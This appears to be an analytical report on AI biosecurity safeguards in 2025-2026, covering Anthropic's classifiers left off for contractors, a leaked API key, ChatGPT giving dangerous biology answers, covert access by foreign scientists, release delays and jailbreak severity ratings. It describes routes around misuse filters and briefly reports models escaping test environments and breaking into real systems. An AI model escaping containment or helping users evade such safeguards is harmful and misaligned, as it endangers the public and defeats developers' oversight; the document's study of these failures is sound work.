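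The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under their proposal, the rating depends on four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

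Applying this to biology would be difficult. Anthropic could check within two weeks whether weaker models found the same software flaws, because anyone can run code and see what it does. Nobody can safely test whether a jailbroken model's advice on a weapon would work, so biologists would have to judge it on paper, as they do in red-teaming. The government might have to decide whether to withdraw a model before the biologists agreed.

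### Why the longest delays were not about biology

The June withdrawal lasted almost twice as long as the ten-day delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a biological test caused in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company's classifiers against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

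| What Anthropic held back | How long | Main reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 10 days | Possible help with biological weapons | Anthropic |
| Public access to a Mythos-level model, from April 2026 | About two months | Hacking | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 after its release, June 2026 | 18 days under export controls | Hacking | US government |
| The next frontier model, from November 2026 | Six weeks or more | Misuse, and the model acting without permission | Anthropic |

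Biological risks may have contributed to the November delay, because Anthropic's misuse classifiers cover weapons as well as hacking. But the main example in Johnson's report is hacking, either by people misusing the model or by the model itself. Models from several companies had escaped their test environments over the summer, and some had broken into real systems.

A possible danger delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a much stronger biological finding in June 2026 did not delay Fable 5, mainly because of the safeguards Anthropic had by then. In February 2025, its ASL-3 protections were not ready, so it had to work out whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed them before releasing it. By June 2026, it could block almost all biology and sell the rest of the model on schedule. The length of a delay is therefore a better indication of how ready a company's safeguards are than of how dangerous its model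 is.

Blocking a whole subject works best when few customers need it. Biology makes up a small share of what people ask Claude, but programming is one of the main reasons they pay for it, and programmers routinely look for flaws in software. A classifier strict enough to stop every hacker would make the model much less useful to some of Anthropic's best customers.

Classifiers on users' requests also do little to help if the model does something dangerous while the company's own staff are using it. In November, IBTimes UK relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about controlling their companies' unreleased models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

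A model that nobody outside the company has used could still help with biological weapons if a thief stole it. While it strengthened its monitoring, Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model it delayed in November. SecureBio is now one of several outside organisations with "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, so its biosecurity specialists could learn of a dangerous ability while a model is still internal.

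## 2026: failures and misuse found after release

A developer that releases a model with safeguards predicts that the safeguards will work on every user and that it will notice when they fail. It can check these predictions only after release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal published some of the first detailed accounts of how such predictions had turned out.

### A gap in Anthropic's classifiers

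AI companies hire contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025, when the company first released a model with ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models without these classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which takes the figures from Anthropic's August Risk Report.

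The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the systems that look for misuse afterwards. Someone would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to find a problem.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with a basic technical background who want a known weapon. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with one of the vendors.

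Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

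The review is good evidence that few contractors openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence about attackers hired as red-teamers, because their questions would have looked like part of the job. If five of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. Staff could have avoided this sampling error by reading all 378 conversations.

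Short conversations also don't rule out a long project. The contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, so one person could have spread the work over many conversations. A search for harmful messages might miss a project made up of harmless-looking questions.

### What the gap did to the case for release

Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 had relied on universal jailbreaks being hard to find and quick to fix. Its public challenge had tested only how hard it was to get past a classifier that was running. With the classifiers off, a contractor didn't need a jailbreak, and without logs Anthropic was unlikely to notice misuse. The model's refusal training may still have stopped some requests.

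Each layer of protection was supposed to work if another failed, but one setting had disabled both the classifiers and the later review. Layers that depend on the same setting give much less protection than the same number of independent layers.

Mowshowitz objects to how long mistakes like this last and how many conversations they affect. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them rather than found a jailbreak.

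Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed its rating of the risk from known weapons at that time from very low to low, a correction that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

Along with the move from "very low" to "low", Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A safety argument can cover only the routes to the model that its writers have thought of. A developer could find some of the others by regularly testing every system that gives people access to the model with requests that the classifiers should block.

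A second failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider warned Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to the company's models. The contractors had used models outside their work, including Mythos Preview, which was available this way for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to Mowshowitz, the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Nobody took the model's weights. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to vetted organisations, and this restriction depended on the security of systems that outsiders could use.

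### Dangerous answers from ChatGPT

OpenAI had treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biological risk, so its case for release also depended on safeguards to stop the model from giving novices dangerous help. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that some users had received such help despite the safeguards.

According to Business Today's summary of the story, a group of ChatGPT users asked about biological weapons and how to make poisons. OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users received step-by-step answers that a person with only high-school biology could have followed.

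These answers are consistent with GPT-5's BioTIER results, in which it refused only about three-quarters of the dangerous questions. The account is good evidence that the safeguards sometimes failed. It is weak evidence that anyone came closer to having a weapon, because an answer can be easy to follow and still be wrong, incomplete or no better than a web search.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but was wary that stricter safeguards would block legitimate research. Business Today does not mention a report to the police. Suspended users can still use any answers they have already saved.

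Outsiders would need to know how many such answers OpenAI found and how many similar requests it had blocked to judge how badly the safeguards had failed. A few failures among millions of users would suggest that the safeguards mostly worked. If one dangerous request in five got through, a novice could keep asking until one did.

### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence about its own services before. All five cases involved people who hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries.

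A classifier uncovered one case in May 2026 when it blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

Anthropic found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days, and the research continued. The service later sent biology requests to rival models that were more likely to answer, while using Claude to help edit the research team's documents.

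Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, later, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave limited help, much of it clerical, and far less than a stronger model could have given. If that is right, the case partly supports the decision to release Sonnet 4 with lighter protection than Opus 4. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the researcher evidently found the help useful enough to keep asking.

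In a third case, a customer of a different covert service used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on dangerous viruses. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The wider blocks on Fable 5 did not protect against someone using Opus 5 directly.

The other two cases involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. The researchers belonged to state-supported programmes and described mostly medical goals. One told Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

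### Weapons work or ordinary science?

Anthropic calls these cases biological misuse, but says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The military institute and the deliberately vague progress reports are grounds for suspicion. The hidden locations are weaker evidence, since anyone in those countries would have to hide their location to use Claude, even for harmless work.

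Gain-of-function research isn't proof of a weapons programme. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, funded the H5N1 studies that caused the dispute in 2011. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It could enforce those rules without deciding what the research was for.

Even the scientists might not know whether their work is for a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A government with intelligence about an institute would have a better chance of finding out than a company that sees only the conversations with its model.

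Outsiders cannot investigate for themselves because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It feared that identifying the scientists could put them in danger. This is a good reason to keep the names from the public, but not from a government that could look into the matter.

Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but it describes telling a government about only one of the five biological cases, the one involving the military institute. It is unclear whether Anthropic reported the other four. Because it gives no names, it is also unclear whether the authorities it told could do anything about a foreign state's laboratory.

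Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably recognise a user's intentions in advanced biology, and that vetted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities. The toxin cases are good evidence for the first conclusion. Vetting would not reveal intentions either, since a state laboratory can provide a real affiliation and a plausible medical project, but it would let the company decide which institutions to trust before their scientists ask anything.

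### From discovery to publication

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the account of the five cases came out on 10 September, about four months after Anthropic had dealt with most of them. The table compares this with the other disclosures.

| | When it began | When the company found out | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off for contractors | May 2025 | Apparently April 2026, when the gap ended | 14 August 2026 | Anthropic |
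| Contractors' use of an API key | Weeks before discovery | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Dangerous answers to ChatGPT users | August 2025 at the earliest | Date not reported | July 2026 | The Wall Street Journal |
| Five cases of scientists using Claude | Dates not given | May 2026 for four; undated for the one using Opus 5 | 10 September 2026 | Anthropic |

No company appears to have been legally required to report any of these events, mainly because nobody was known to have been harmed. The contractors' use of the API key came closest to being reportable, since European rules also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but the contractors did not take model weights or get into Anthropic's core networks.

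The August Risk Report came six months after the first, the longest interval Anthropic's policy allows. A regular schedule gives the company a set time to admit mistakes, but it can also delay the admission. Anthropic released Fable 5, whose safety depended heavily on classifiers, after ending the classifier gap but before describing it in the Risk Report. Anyone judging that release would have wanted to know that the company's earlier classifiers had been off for 50,000 people.

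People may also miss what a developer publishes. The Risk Report is 186 pages long, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model. The Next Web found that most coverage focused on a different risk, models acting against their developers' wishes.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for revealing much that it did not have to. The company says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web found no comparable publication from a rival. Companies are hard to compare because a developer that has published no such failures may have better safeguards or may not have looked for gaps.

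Nobody outside Anthropic had checked its review of the contractors' conversations when the Risk Report came out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

### The misuse nobody detects

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. The total would be about 50 if the search caught 70% of such projects, or about 500 if it caught 7%. The number of cases a company finds depends as much on how well it searches as on how much misuse there is, so a rise may just reflect better monitoring.

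The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that none of its five biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards may have kept these scientists away, or the scientists may have found weaker models good enough. Someone may also have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

The absence of an attack is also weak evidence that a release was safe, because a company could make a serious mistake and see nothing go wrong for a long time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Risk Report treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from novel weapons. Even if the true risk were five times as high, about 1% a year, 99 years out of 100 would pass without one.

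Anthropic's estimate starts with a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group will try to develop such a weapon. Mowshowitz thinks this is too low for large states, given their history. If any of the five cases was part of a weapons programme, that would support his view. A government that investigated the cases could therefore improve the estimates behind future releases if it told Anthropic what it found.

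Developers could also measure how much misuse they miss. A company could ask biologists to carry out realistic but harmless projects through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who monitor for misuse. A low count of real cases would be reassuring if the staff found nine out of ten of these projects, but would be little evidence of how people were using the model if they found only one.
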